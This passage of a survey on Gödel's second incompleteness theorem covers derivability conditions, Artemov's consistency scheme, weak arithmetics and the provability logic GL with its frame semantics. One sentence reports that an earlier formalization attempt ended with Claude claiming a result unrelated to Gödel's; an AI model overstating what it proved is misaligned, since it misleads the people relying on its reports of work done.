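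### Kreisel's answer to Henkin

Kreisel answered Henkin's question about "this sentence is provable" by varying the provability formula. A simple version of his idea needs a language with terms for primitive recursive functions, in which a sentence can contain a term denoting its own code. Let Prov(x) be the standard formula ∃p Prf(p, x).

To get a provable sentence, let h be a term that denotes the code of "h = h or Prov(h)", and define Prov₁(x) as "x = h or Prov(x)". The sentence Prov₁(h) is then "h = h or Prov(h)", whose code is h, so it expresses its own provability in the sense of Prov₁. T proves this sentence because T proves h = h. Since h is therefore the code of a theorem, Prov₁ is true of exactly the codes of theorems.

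To get a refutable sentence, let j denote the code of "j ≠ j and Prov(j)", and define Prov₂(x) as "x ≠ j and Prov(x)". The sentence Prov₂(j) expresses its own provability in the sense of Prov₂, and T refutes it because j = j. If T is consistent, this sentence is not a theorem, so Prov₂ is still true of exactly the codes of theorems even though it excludes j.

This does not contradict Löb's theorem, because D2 fails for Prov₂. Let J be the sentence Prov₂(j). T proves ⊥→J. If D2 held, then by D1 and D2, T would prove Prov₂(⌜⊥⌝)→Prov₂(⌜J⌝). But T refutes Prov₂(⌜J⌝), so it would also refute Prov₂(⌜⊥⌝), which is equivalent to □⊥. T would then prove Con(T).

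### Which conditions each consistency statement needs

D1–D3 are enough to make ¬□⊥ unprovable. Whether we need all of them depends partly on how we state consistency. *A note on derivability conditions* compares three versions:

- Hilbert and Bernays: no formula is provable together with its negation.
- Löb: ¬□⊥.
- Gödel: some formula is not provable.

For the standard predicate, T proves that the three statements are equivalent. For any predicate that satisfies D1, Hilbert and Bernays's version implies Löb's, and Löb's implies Gödel's, but the converses can fail. A weaker statement is easier to prove, so we need stronger conditions to show that T does not prove it.

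Robert Jeroslow's 1973 paper concerns Hilbert and Bernays's version, and accounts of it disagree. Grobner writes that Jeroslow slightly modified the consistency statement and so needed only D1 and D2. According to *A note on derivability conditions*, Jeroslow dispensed with D2 and used a strengthened D3, which covers □t for every primitive recursive term t that denotes the code of a sentence. For a Σ1 predicate, Σ1-completeness inside T (T ⊢ σ→□σ for every Σ1 sentence σ) can be used instead of the strengthened D3. The short proof starts with a Σ1 sentence σ such that T ⊢ σ ↔ □¬σ, which exists by the diagonal lemma.

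1. T ⊢ σ → □¬σ, by the choice of σ.
2. T ⊢ σ → □σ, by Σ1-completeness inside T.
3. So T proves that if σ holds, some formula is provable together with its negation.
4. If T proved that this never happens, it would prove ¬σ, hence □¬σ by D1, and hence σ.

A consistent T therefore does not prove Hilbert and Bernays's statement, and the argument does not use D2. D1 and D2 alone are not enough to make any of the three consistency statements unprovable, because Feferman's predicate satisfies both conditions and PA proves all three statements for it. The same failure occurs for some Σ1 predicates, so it is not due only to the complexity of Feferman's predicate.

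Without D2, however, we can't extend the result to ¬□⊥. Hilbert and Bernays's conditions have the same limitation. The first is that □A→□B is provable whenever A→B is. The second is that a proof of "for all x, F(x)" gives a proof of F(n) for every n. The third is Σ1-completeness restricted to formulas with bounded quantifiers, with free variables allowed. Kurahashi (2019), in *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem*, constructs Rosser predicates that satisfy all three. For such a predicate, T proves ¬□⊥ but does not prove that no formula is provable together with its negation.

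D1–D3 are not enough for Gödel's version either. They imply that T ⊢ □⊥→□B for each sentence B, but not that T proves the general statement "if ⊥ is provable, then every formula is". T may therefore prove that some formula is unprovable without proving ¬□⊥. Franco Montagna's conditions, described earlier as a way to do without D3, rule this out because they include D2 as a single general statement.

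In July 2025, *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem* weakened the requirements for ¬□⊥ by replacing D2 with two simpler principles:

- E: if T ⊢ A↔B, then T ⊢ □A↔□B.
- C: T ⊢ (□A∧□B) → □(A∧B).

These conditions, together with D1 and D3, are enough. Let G be a sentence such that T ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G, where □ is now any predicate satisfying all of them.

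1. T ⊢ □G → □¬□G, by E.
2. T ⊢ □G → □□G, by D3.
3. T ⊢ □G → □(¬□G∧□G), by C.
4. T ⊢ □G → □⊥, by E, because ¬□G∧□G is equivalent to ⊥.

The rest of the proof is the same as before. D2 implies both E and C, but the paper shows that E, C and D3 together are strictly weaker than D2 and D3. Without C, lines 1 and 2 still show that T does not prove every instance of "if A is provable, then ¬A is not provable".

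The paper also proves that a Σ1 predicate satisfying C and D3 can't satisfy Rosser's rule that T ⊢ ¬A implies T ⊢ ¬□A. This sharpens the earlier result about Rosser's predicate by showing that it can't satisfy D3 together with even C, a small part of D2. Another theorem shows that the first of Hilbert and Bernays's conditions is redundant for their theorem, which answers a question from the 2019 note.

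The table summarizes the main results for Σ1 predicates that satisfy D1.

| Consistency statement | Enough to make it unprovable | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| No formula is provable together with its negation | Σ1-completeness inside T; or E and D3; or Hilbert and Bernays's conditions | D2 alone; D3 alone |
| ¬□⊥ | D2 and D3; or E, C and D3 | Σ1-completeness inside T; Hilbert and Bernays's conditions |
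| Some formula is not provable | D2 and the provability of logical axioms, each as a general statement | D2 and D3 |

### What a formula must do to express consistency

These theorems identify the formulas for which unprovability holds, but not the ones that mean "T is consistent". Kreisel came to regard conditions like D1–D3 as the criterion for whether a formula expresses provability in T. He argued that a formula hardly does so if T can't prove facts about it as simple as D2. Visser (2026), in *On a Theorem by Bezboruah and Shepherdson*, connects this with Kreisel's reply to Henkin. He suggests, though he calls this speculation, that Kreisel reversed his view after Löb showed that a few natural conditions settle Henkin's question.

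Visser finds the argument unconvincing. If a formula expresses consistency when we interpret it in the natural numbers, he sees no reason why it should lose that meaning because a particular theory proves too little about it. Mathematicians ask whether a theorem is provable without the axiom of choice, and nobody objects that dropping the axiom changes what the theorem means.

The conditions are also too easy to satisfy. The formula x = x satisfies D1–D3 because T proves that it holds for every number. With x = x as the provability predicate, ¬□⊥ becomes the negation of a trivial theorem. A consistent T does not prove this negation, but we learn nothing about proofs from that.

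The failed version of Coquand's machine formalization had a similar fault. Its specification allowed thmT, the function that decodes proofs, to accept false ones. The flaw had not shown up in the first incompleteness theorem. The half that Coquand needed, that a proof of G leads to a contradiction, holds as long as thmT lists every theorem, even if it also lists other formulas. In the corrected version, thmT returns the code of 0 = 0 for any number that does not code a derivation, so it lists only theorems. An even earlier attempt, based on a paper that contained a false theorem, had also ended with Claude claiming a result that had little to do with Gödel's.

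Saitou and Noguchi separate the general argument from the choice of formula. Their general definition of a provability predicate requires only D1, so the formula x = x qualifies. They state a further condition separately, that T ⊢ □A implies T ⊢ A, which x = x violates if T is consistent. Only their final theorem depends on the explicit formula for Con(T).

Feferman also restricted how one constructs the formula. Requiring a Σ1 description of the axioms and the usual definition of proof excludes both π and Rosser's predicate. He later proposed presenting a formal system by the inductive rules that generate its formulas and theorems, so that the formal definition follows the informal one clause by clause. This is closer to how logicians recognise a correct definition than checking a list of theorems about it, but they still have to judge whether the clauses match.

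In 2011, Visser sought a "coordinate-free" second incompleteness theorem, one that does not depend on a particular numbering, proof system or provability formula. For finitely axiomatized theories that can handle finite sequences, he characterized the consistency statement uniquely, up to provable equivalence in elementary arithmetic. He did this using interpretations, which are translations under which one theory proves the axioms of another. Theories with infinitely many axioms, such as PA, are harder because how the axioms are described can still matter.

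The result also depends on the numbering. Suppose we give even codes to the theorems of T and odd codes to all other strings. Then "x is even" is true of exactly the codes of theorems. T proves that the code of ⊥ is odd, which is the corresponding consistency statement. D1–D3 all hold, because T correctly decides whether any particular number is even. The diagonal lemma fails, because if T proved that a sentence G is equivalent to "the code of G is odd", G would be a theorem exactly when it was not.

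Such a numbering isn't computable, since a program that computed it could decide which sentences are theorems of T. In *On the Invariance of Gödel's Second Theorem with regard to Numberings*, Grabmayr (2018) proves that the second incompleteness theorem holds for all numberings that meet a criterion of acceptability. He stresses that D1–D3 do not suffice, because the diagonal lemma also depends on the numbering. His result removes much of the apparent arbitrariness, since we can exclude the even–odd numbering without appealing to the theorem we want to prove.

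Michael Detlefsen questioned the use of the second incompleteness theorem against Hilbert. In a 1986 book on Hilbert's program, he argued that one must show that every formula suited to Hilbert's purposes satisfies the derivability conditions, not just that one natural consistency formula is unprovable. He did not think anyone had done so. A Hilbertian might, for example, prefer a Rosser-style theory, which accepts a proof only if no earlier proof has a conflicting conclusion. Such a theory is consistent by design, but it would no longer work like the theories whose consistency Hilbert wanted to establish. One would have to check all the smaller codes to know that a proof counts, and combining two accepted proofs might not give an accepted proof.

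### Artemov's consistency scheme

Sergei Artemov accepts that PA does not prove Con(PA), but he denies that Con(PA) is the right way to express consistency. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, starts from Hilbert's idea that no actual derivation ends in a contradiction. Every actual derivation has an ordinary number as its code. The quantifier in Con(PA), however, ranges over all elements of a model, so in a nonstandard model it also covers elements that do not code derivations. He therefore represents consistency by an infinite list, or *scheme*, of sentences:

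"0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", "1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", "2 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", …

PA proves each of these sentences, but a proof of the scheme has to cover all of them uniformly. *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) defines such a proof as a pair. The *selector* is a primitive recursive function s that takes n to the code of a proof of the nth sentence, and the *verifier* is a single proof in PA that s works for every n. The pair is a finite object that a machine can check.

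Mathematicians already use proofs of this kind. Complete induction, for example, lets us assume a property for all smaller numbers when proving it for x. We prove this principle for each formula ψ by applying ordinary induction to "ψ holds of every number below x". This method gives a proof in PA for each ψ, and PA can prove that the method always works.

For consistency, the selector calculates a bound n on the complexity of the formulas in a given derivation, then applies the argument with the truth predicate Trₙ from the proof that PA is reflexive. PA proves that this always succeeds:

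PA ⊢ for all x, s(x) codes a proof of "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1".

Inferring A from "there is a proof of A" requires reflection, which Löb's theorem restricts. Artemov needs only the implication from "t codes a proof of A" to A for a particular number t, and PA always proves this implication. If t codes a proof of A, PA proves A, and if it does not, PA refutes "t codes a proof of A". So whenever PA has a selector proof of a scheme, it also proves each sentence in the scheme, and selector proofs add no new theorems to PA.

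But a selector proof does not by itself support the claim that PA is consistent. Grobner gives a much simpler selector that works for any theory T containing elementary arithmetic. Given x, it checks whether x codes a proof of 0 = 1. If x does not, the selector writes out the check as a formal proof. If x does, the selector extends that proof to a proof of "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1", since anything follows from a contradiction. T proves that this always works, even if T is inconsistent.

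Artemov discusses the same trick and excludes it by requiring a second component, an ordinary mathematical proof of consistency from which one obtains the selector. The truth-predicate argument meets this requirement. To the objection that this relies on informal judgement, he replies that those on Gödel's side also rely on it when they reject Rosser's predicate. The reply is fair, but it weakens his claim that trusting PA now reduces to checking a single finite certificate, since a proof checker would also accept the trick's certificate. The grounds for confidence must therefore come from the informal argument, which assumes the truth of PA's axioms and induction for formulas of every complexity.

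Nonstandard models also give less support to the scheme than Artemov suggests. In the natural numbers, Con(PA) is true exactly when no actual derivation ends in 0 = 1, so nonstandard elements do not affect its intended meaning. The verifier's conclusion also begins with "for all x", and in a nonstandard model this quantifier covers the same additional elements. If this disqualifies Con(PA) as a statement about actual derivations, it should disqualify the verifier's conclusion as well.

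One of Artemov's own examples shows that a selector proof may give little assurance of consistency. The example starts with PA and repeatedly adds the consistency of the current theory as an axiom. The union of these theories has a selector proof of its own consistency, because any derivation uses finitely many axioms and so belongs to some stage, whose consistency is a later axiom. But someone who doubts that the stage is consistent would hardly accept that axiom.

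A scheme may have no selector proof even if PA proves every instance of it, as Gadsby (2025) shows in *Properties of Selector Proofs*. For example, PA can't give a selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA). It can for some proper extensions of PA, such as PA with a weakened consistency axiom called slow consistency. Gadsby also proved that if PA can verify that all the selected proofs stay within one finite part of PA, then PA proves the corresponding "for all x" sentence, because it can show that whatever this part proves is true. So any selector proof of PA's consistency must draw on ever larger parts of PA.

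Grobner extends Artemov's construction to set theory. In his view, the construction identifies a kind of uniform proof that lies between proving each instance and proving Con(T), and it does not challenge Gödel's theorem. Artemov goes further and argues that it removes a supposed logical barrier to theorem provers and AI systems that verify themselves. Such a system can verify that any particular derivation does not end in a contradiction. But to accept A when it has established only that a proof of A exists, it needs the step from □A to A, which selector proofs do not provide.

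## Theories too weak for the usual proof

The usual proof of the second incompleteness theorem relies on D2 and D3, whose proofs rely on induction. Robinson's Q has no induction axioms. It satisfies D1, but it proves so few general laws that it does not even rule out a number that is its own successor. The axioms of Q all still hold if we add such an element, ∞, to the natural numbers and let every sum and product involving it equal ∞, except that a product with 0 is 0.

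D2 and D3 depend on general facts about coded lists and numerals that are proved by induction, which Q lacks. According to *The metamathematics of very weak arithmetics* (Franks 2005), the derivability conditions fail for the standard provability predicate of Q. The usual proof therefore does not settle whether Q proves Con(Q).

### Bezboruah and Shepherdson's theorem

In 1976 Amala Bezboruah and John Shepherdson proved that Q does not prove Con(Q). Their theorem covers a stronger theory, PA⁻, which has the usual algebraic laws for addition, multiplication and order but no induction. Visser re-examined the theorem in March 2026 and states it for a toy theory with only two sentences, ⊥ and ⊥→⊥. The toy theory's only axiom is ⊥→⊥, and its only rule is modus ponens. PA⁻ does not prove that this theory is consistent.

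It is obviously consistent. Modus ponens yields ⊥ only from ⊥→⊥ and an earlier ⊥, so the first ⊥ in a list could not be derived. But this argument uses a form of induction, because it assumes that any list containing ⊥ has a first ⊥. Bezboruah and Shepherdson built a nonstandard model of PA⁻ containing a coded list that starts with infinitely many copies of ⊥→⊥ and ends with infinitely many copies of ⊥, ordered like the negative integers …, −3, −2, −1. Every ⊥ has another ⊥ before it, so every line follows the rules, and the last line is ⊥.

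The same list counts as a proof of ⊥ in any theory that contains the toy theory. So PA⁻ does not prove Con(Q), and neither does Q, because Q is part of PA⁻.

Bezboruah and Shepherdson coded lists with Gödel's β function. Visser proves the theorem for a different coding, in which a list is a 2 × 2 matrix of natural numbers with determinant 1. Every such matrix is a product of two basic matrices in exactly one way, so it can represent a string of two symbols. He starts with a model of all true arithmetical sentences and, in it, a list with a nonstandard number of copies of ⊥→⊥ followed by a nonstandard number of copies of ⊥. This is not a proof, because its first ⊥ is unsupported. He then removes elements from the model so that the whole list stays but the part before the first ⊥ disappears. In the smaller model, nothing marks the place where ⊥ first appears, and the list becomes a proof of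 ⊥. (Visser credits ChatGPT with an early version of one estimate in this argument.)

The smaller model still satisfies every true sentence that consists of "for all" quantifiers followed by a formula with no quantifiers, not even bounded ones. PA⁻ therefore can't prove the consistency statement for the toy theory even with all these sentences added as axioms. The consistency statement is not itself one of these axioms because it contains bounded quantifiers.

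By Kreisel's criterion, such results are not about consistency, because Q proves too little about the formula. Bezboruah and Shepherdson conceded the point. They called their own result "devoid of any philosophical interest" and wrote that in Q the formula expresses only an algebraic property. Franks also agrees with Kreisel, holding that a theory proves its own consistency only if it proves enough about the formula for it to count as a consistency statement in that theory.

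Visser, who rejects the criterion, notes that Kreisel apparently let the same sentence express the consistency of Q in stronger theories. He adds that the criterion doesn't settle where to draw the line. With a well-chosen coding, PA⁻ satisfies D2 and the rule form of Löb's theorem, although Visser thinks it very unlikely that PA⁻ proves its Gödel sentence equivalent to its consistency statement.

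### Where the derivability conditions return

The theory IΔ0 is Q plus induction for formulas whose quantifiers are all bounded. It proves the ordinary laws of arithmetic. Rohit Parikh showed that if IΔ0 proves that for every x there is a y with a property expressed by a bounded formula, it also proves that there is such a y below a fixed polynomial in x. So IΔ0 does not prove that 2^x exists for every x.

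Coding proofs in IΔ0 is difficult because it involves substituting one string for a symbol throughout another. The length of the result can be close to the product of the two strings' lengths. Under an efficient coding, a string's code has roughly as many digits as the string has symbols. So if the two strings have codes m and n, the code of the result can be about as large as m#n, defined as 2 to the power |m|·|n|, where |n| is the number of binary digits of n. No polynomial bounds this function, so IΔ0 does not prove that substitution always has a result.

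Samuel Buss's theory S¹₂ includes the function #. Its induction goes from x/2 (rounded down) to x and applies to formulas that describe a search for a short, quickly checkable object. Buss (1998) shows in *First-Order Proof Theory of Arithmetic* that D1–D3 hold for theories containing S¹₂. D3 holds because proofs can be checked in polynomial time, and S¹₂ proves that whenever a polynomial-time check succeeds, its success is provable in S¹₂.

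Freund's coding of lists and the ordinary numerals are both too long for these theories. Each new entry in a list roughly doubles the number of digits in its code, and the numeral for a million contains a million copies of S. Buss instead builds numerals by doubling, so a numeral's length is proportional to the number of binary digits in the number it represents. With shorter codes and numerals, Gödel's argument works as before.

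### Cuts

Although Q lacks induction, it often proves the base case and the induction step. For example, let A(z) mean that (x + y) + z = x + (y + z) for all x and y. Q proves A(0) and that A(z) implies A(z + 1). It cannot prove that every number satisfies A, but an argument in Q can be restricted to the numbers that do.

A *definable cut* of T is a formula J(x) such that T proves that 0 satisfies J and that if x satisfies J, then so do x + 1 and every number below x. If T is PA, it proves by induction that every number satisfies J. A weaker T still proves J(n) for each particular n, but it may not prove J(x) for all x.

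Robert Solovay found a way to shorten a cut to one with better closure properties. Suppose we have already restricted J to numbers that obey the basic laws of addition. Let J′(x) mean that y + x satisfies J whenever y does. If x₁ and x₂ satisfy J′ and y satisfies J, then y + x₁ satisfies J, and so does (y + x₁) + x₂. By associativity, x₁ + x₂ satisfies J′. The new cut is closed under addition even if the old one was closed only under adding 1. Similar steps give closure under multiplication and #, and Q has a cut J on which it proves all the axioms of S¹₂. Every theorem of S¹₂ therefore becomes a theorem of Q when we restrict its quantifiers to J.

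In 1985 Pavel Pudlák used cuts to extend a stronger form of the second incompleteness theorem to all theories containing Q. He proved that *if T is consistent and contains Q, there is no definable cut I for which T proves that no number in I codes a proof of ⊥ in T.*

1. Shorten I to a cut J inside it on which T proves the axioms of S¹₂.
2. If no number in I codes a proof of ⊥, then no number in J does. So on J, T proves all the axioms of V, the theory S¹₂ + Con(T).
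3. Restricting quantifiers to J turns a proof of ⊥ in V into a proof of ⊥ in T. V can prove this, so V ⊢ Con(T)→Con(V).
4. Con(T) is an axiom of V, so V ⊢ Con(V). Since D1–D3 hold for V, the second incompleteness theorem applies, and V is inconsistent.
5. By step 3, T is inconsistent.

If we take I to be all the numbers, we get the usual statement that T does not prove Con(T). The proof uses D2 and D3 only for V, not for T.

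Two consistency statements that are provably equivalent may no longer be so when restricted to a cut. Gödel–Bernays set theory (GB) adds classes to the set theory ZF, and it proves that it is consistent if and only if ZF is. Willard (2011) reports in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* that GB also proves that no number in a certain cut codes a proof of ⊥ in ZF. By Pudlák's theorem, GB does not prove the corresponding statement about its own proofs for any cut. Translating a GB proof into a ZF proof can make it enormously longer, so the translated proof may lie outside the cut.

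Pudlák's theorem and Bezboruah and Shepherdson's have the same consequence for Q, but Visser regards them as different theorems. Pudlák's holds for any reasonable proof system and also covers strong theories. Bezboruah and Shepherdson's does not apply to theories with enough induction to find the first ⊥, but for theories with less induction, it also rules out proofs of the toy theory's consistency.

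### Elementary arithmetic does not prove that Q is consistent

Elementary arithmetic, or IΔ0 + exp, adds to IΔ0 the axiom that powers always exist. Alex Wilkie and Jeff Paris showed in 1987 that it does not prove Con(Q), even though it is much stronger than Q. Pudlák's argument does not establish this, because Q has no cut on which exponentiation works, and there is no other translation of IΔ0 + exp into Q.

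Buss gives a version of their proof. Let S be IΔ0 with # added, and let Conₖ(S) state that S has no proof of ⊥ in which every formula has complexity at most k.

1. For each k, IΔ0 + exp proves Conₖ(S). Cut elimination replaces a proof of complexity k by one that contains only bounded formulas. This requires a fixed number of exponentials, depending on k. A truth predicate for bounded formulas then shows that the new proof does not end in ⊥.
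2. Conversely, suppose IΔ0 + exp proves a sentence "for all x, π(x)" of the same simple form as a consistency statement. The proof uses exponentiation a limited number of times, so S proves π(x) for every x for which a tower of exponentials of some fixed height exists. For each particular x, S proves with the help of cuts that this tower exists, and the complexity of the formulas depends only on the height. If π(x) were false for some x, S would also refute it, contrary to Conₖ(S) for some fixed k. All this is provable in S, so S + Conₖ(S) proves the sentence.
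3. If IΔ0 + exp proved Con(S), then S + Conₖ(S) would prove it too, for some k. But a diagonal argument shows that S + Conₖ(S) does not even prove Conₘ(S) for some larger m.
4. Q proves the axioms of S on a cut, so Con(Q) implies Con(S), and weak arithmetic proves this. Therefore IΔ0 + exp does not prove Con(Q).

As with PA and its finite parts, IΔ0 + exp proves each partial consistency statement but not the general one. Handling all proofs at once requires exponential towers whose height grows with the complexity of the proof. With an added axiom that such towers always exist, the theory proves the consistency of IΔ0, and hence of Q.

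### Theories that prove their own consistency

Since the early 1990s Dan Willard has constructed consistent theories that prove their own consistency. He writes addition and multiplication as relations, so that Add(x, y, z) means x + y = z. A theory can then contain the laws of addition without implying that every sum exists. It would need a separate axiom for each of the claims that x + 1 exists for every x, that every sum exists and that every product exists. Logicians call an operation *total* in a theory when the theory proves that the operation always has a result.

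The notion of proof also matters. Ordinary (Hilbert-style) proofs use modus ponens. A *semantic tableau* proof starts from the negation of the sentence to be proved and breaks it into parts until every branch contains a contradiction. Tableaux prove the same theorems but do not allow modus ponens, so one cannot prove a lemma and then use it. Weak theories do not prove that the two methods are equivalent, because removing modus ponens from a proof again requires exponential towers.

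| Operations the theory makes total | Does it prove its own consistency? |
|---|---|
| None | Some theories do, for ordinary proofs |
| Adding 1 | Natural theories do not, for ordinary proofs |
| Adding 1 and addition | Some theories do, for tableau proofs |
| Adding 1, addition and multiplication | Natural theories do not, even for tableau proofs |

The second row extends Pudlák's theorem. Willard attributes it to Solovay, who told him of it in 1994 but never published a full proof.

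Willard's theories contain an axiom stating that there is no proof of 0 = 1 from the other axioms together with this one. This is the sentence C from earlier, which makes any theory with enough arithmetic inconsistent. Proving consistency from this axiom takes one line. It is harder to show that the theory with the axiom is consistent, which Willard does from outside the theory. Apart from the missing totality axioms, these theories need not be weak, and many of them prove every Π1 theorem of PA, written with relations instead of functions.

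Theories that prove their own consistency do not contradict the second incompleteness theorem, because its proof requires large numbers. Joining two proofs gives a proof with a larger code, and a theory in which adding 1 is not total cannot prove that this larger number exists. Pudlák's argument also fails, because it uses a cut, which must be closed under adding 1. If addition is total but the proofs are tableaux, the lack of modus ponens blocks D2. Multiplication reaches much larger numbers than addition does. Repeatedly doubling 2 adds one binary digit each time, whereas repeatedly squaring it roughly doubles the number of digits.

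An axiom asserting a theory's own consistency gives no reason to trust that theory. Willard compares such an axiom to an instinctive faith in one's own consistency and accepts that this is less than a proof.

*A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (Pakhomov, 2019) avoids the self-referential axiom. Its theory describes levels of sets, where V₀ is empty and Vₙ₊₁ contains all subsets of Vₙ. The axioms state that sets with the same elements are equal, that any property picks out a subset of a given set, and that each set has a least level that includes it. There is also an axiom "n exists" for each particular number n. Any finite group of these axioms holds in some finite level, which has a largest number, so the theory does not prove that every number has a successor. It still proves its own consistency for ordinary proofs.

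Each level Vₙ is about as large as a tower of 2s of height n. If a number p codes a proof, a structure of this size can satisfy all the axioms used in the proof, so the proof cannot end in a contradiction. Pakhomov carries out this argument in elementary arithmetic for every p such that a tower of height p exists. These numbers form a cut. He then shows that a higher-order version of his theory proves exactly the Π1 sentences that elementary arithmetic proves on this cut, and extends the consistency result to the first-order theory.

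### Which hypothesis does the work

Gödel's proof uses induction, but the theorem does not depend on it, since Pudlák's result covers Q. T also does not have to satisfy D2 and D3 for its own provability predicate, as long as they hold for a theory that T can reproduce on a cut. For ordinary proofs, the decisive assumption is that adding 1 is total. Solovay's extension needs only this assumption, the facts that 0 is not a successor and that different numbers have different successors, and the usual algebraic laws for addition and multiplication, treated as relations.

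Those general laws matter too, as the theory R illustrates. Its axioms give the sums and products of particular numbers and, for each particular n, list the numbers up to n. By Bezboruah and Shepherdson's theorem, R does not prove Con(R). But Visser points out that R can prove a translation of all its own axioms together with a suitably written Con(R). This is impossible for Q, because Pudlák's theorem shows that no consistent theory can prove, under any translation, the axioms of Q together with a statement of that theory's own consistency.

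## The modal logic GL and its possible-worlds semantics

For theories that contain IΣ1, most of the proofs so far have used only conditions D1–D3, propositional logic and a sentence from the diagonal lemma. These proofs did not otherwise depend on how □A refers to codes and proofs. We can therefore treat □ as a basic symbol and study its laws directly, as modal logic does for "it is necessary that".

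### Gödel's remark and S4

Gödel suggested this in a short paper of 1933 on intuitionistic logic, in which asserting a sentence amounts to claiming a proof of it. He translated its formulas into classical logic with an added operator for "provable". In the version that Noguchi (2026), in *Embeddings of Propositional Logics into the Provability Logics S and D*, describes, the translation puts □ in front of every letter and every implication. The laws Gödel needed for □ form the modal system now known as S4. It has the rule "from A infer □A", called necessitation, and three axioms:

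- □(A→B) → (□A→□B)
- □A → □□A
- □A → A

The necessitation rule corresponds to D1, and the first two axioms to D2 and D3. The third axiom is reflection. Every instance of it is true if T is sound, but applying necessitation to it gives □(□A→A) for every A. When A is ⊥, this means that T proves Con(T), which is impossible if T is consistent. Nogina (2014), in *On Logic of Formal Provability and Explicit Proofs*, notes that Gödel saw this conflict.

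As Nogina puts it, this left two open problems. The first was to find an exact interpretation of S4 in terms of proofs, and the second was to find modal axioms for provability in PA, which already had an exact meaning. Artemov solved the first in 1995 by replacing □A with statements of the form "t is a proof of A", for which reflection is provable. GL, named after Gödel and Löb, solves the second.

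### The axioms of GL

Modal formulas consist of letters p, q, …, the propositional connectives and □. GL has these axioms and rules:

- every propositional tautology, including those with modal formulas in place of letters
- distribution: □(A→B) → (□A→□B)
- Löb's axiom: □(□A→A) → □A
- modus ponens: from A and A→B, infer B
- necessitation: from A, infer □A

Necessitation applies only to theorems of GL, not to temporary assumptions. We write GL ⊢ A if A is a theorem.

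Löb's axiom is the formalized version of Löb's theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it first appeared as a modal principle in a 1963 paper by Timothy Smiley that concerned the logical basis of ethics and did not discuss arithmetic.

We don't need D3, □A→□□A, as an axiom. We can derive it by applying Löb's axiom to A∧□A and using only necessitation, distribution and propositional logic for the other steps, as we saw when comparing Löb's rule with Löb's axiom.

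Saitou and Noguchi call this proof a tedious puzzle and simply include □A→□□A among the axioms in their Lean development.

Adding reflection to GL would make it inconsistent, because every formula would then be provable by Löb's theorem.

Every theorem of GL becomes a theorem of T when we replace the propositional letters with arithmetical sentences and read □ as provability in T. This holds because T proves every translated axiom and the theorems of T are closed under both rules. Solovay's completeness theorems concern the converse.

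### Frames and truth at a point

To show that a formula is not a theorem of GL, we need a way to make it false while the axioms stay true. Possible-worlds models provide one. A frame is a nonempty set of points with a relation that determines which points each point sees. A model also specifies which letters are true at each point. The connectives work as usual at each point, and □ looks ahead:

- □A is true at x if A is true at every point that x sees.
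- ◇A is true at x if A is true at some point that x sees.

A formula is *valid* on a frame if it is true at every point, whichever letters we make true where.

If no world is accessible from x, □A is true at x for every formula A, including ⊥. Such a world resembles a model of T + ¬Con(T), in which every sentence counts as provable.

Distribution is valid on every frame, and both rules preserve validity. The other laws are valid only on frames whose relation meets certain conditions. For example, □p→p is valid exactly when every point sees itself, and □p→□□p is valid exactly when the relation is transitive, meaning that if x sees y and y sees z, then x sees z.

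### The frame condition for Löb's axiom

Löb's axiom is valid on a frame exactly when the frame's relation is transitive and has no infinite ascending chain, meaning an infinite sequence x₀, x₁, x₂, … in which each point is related to the next. The points of a chain may repeat, so this condition also excludes loops and points related to themselves.

Suppose first that the relation satisfies both conditions but □(□p→p)→□p is false at some point x. Then □(□p→p) is true at x and □p is false.

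1. Since □p is false at x, x sees a point y₁ where p is false.
2. Since □(□p→p) is true at x, □p→p is true at y₁. As p is false there, □p must be false too.
3. So y₁ sees a point y₂ where p is false. By transitivity, x also sees y₂.
4. We can now repeat steps 2 and 3 with y₂ in place of y₁, and so on forever. This gives an infinite ascending chain, which contradicts our assumption.

Conversely, if either condition fails, we can choose the worlds where p is true so that Löb's axiom is false at some world.

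Suppose there is an infinite ascending chain x₀, x₁, x₂, …, in which each point sees the next. Let p be false at the points of the chain and true everywhere else. At each point of the chain, □p is false because p is false at the next point, so □p→p is true. At all other points, □p→p is true because p is. So □(□p→p) is true at x₀, but □p is false.

If the relation is not transitive, there are points x, y and z such that x sees y and y sees z, but x does not see z. Let p be false at y and z and true everywhere else. Since y sees z, □p is false at y, so □p→p is true there. At any other point that x sees, p is true, so □p→p is true. Hence □(□p→p) is true at x. But x sees y, where p is false, so □p is false at x.

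*A formal proof of modal completeness for provability logic* (Perini Brogi, 2021) reports a machine-checked proof of both directions in the proof assistant HOL Light. The paper points out that no first-order formula about the relation can express the absence of infinite chains, but a single modal axiom can if the relation is transitive.

Löb's axiom is easier to picture in its contrapositive form, ◇q → ◇(q∧¬◇q), where q stands for ¬p. If q is true at some point accessible from x, then it is true at some point accessible from x that has no further q-points accessible from it. In arithmetic, this formula is the second incompleteness theorem for the theory T + q. If T + q is consistent, it remains consistent when we add the statement that T + q is inconsistent.

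In a finite transitive frame, every infinite chain repeats a point, and by transitivity that point is accessible from itself. So such a frame satisfies Löb's axiom exactly when it is *irreflexive*, meaning that no point is accessible from itself.

### Two countermodels

The formula □p∨□¬p means that T decides p. It is false at a point a when □p and □¬p are both false there, so a must see one point where p is false and another where p is true. These two points can be dead ends.

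| Point | Sees | p | □p | □¬p | □p∨□¬p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b and c | true | false | false | false |
| b | nothing | true | true | true | true |
| c | nothing | false | true | true | true |

The relation is transitive and irreflexive, so all theorems of GL are true at a. Since □p∨□¬p is false at a, it is not a theorem. The truth value of p at a does not matter.

A model with a single point is enough to refute reflection, □p→p. If no point is accessible from it and p is false there, □p is still vacuously true. □⊥ is also true at this point, which corresponds to the theory being inconsistent, but reflection can fail even where □⊥ is false. Suppose a model has two points, the second is the only point accessible from the first, and p is true only at the second. Then at the first point □p is true, while p and □⊥ are both false.

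| Point | Sees | p | □p | □⊥ | □p→p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | e | false | true | false | false |
| e | nothing | true | true | true | true |

Here ¬□⊥ is true at d, but □p→p is still false. So GL does not prove ¬□⊥→(□p→p) either, which fits the fact that a theory's consistency does not imply that what it proves is true. Solovay's theorem lets us turn such countermodels into arithmetical sentences that, when substituted for the formula's variables, give a sentence T does not prove.

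### Completeness

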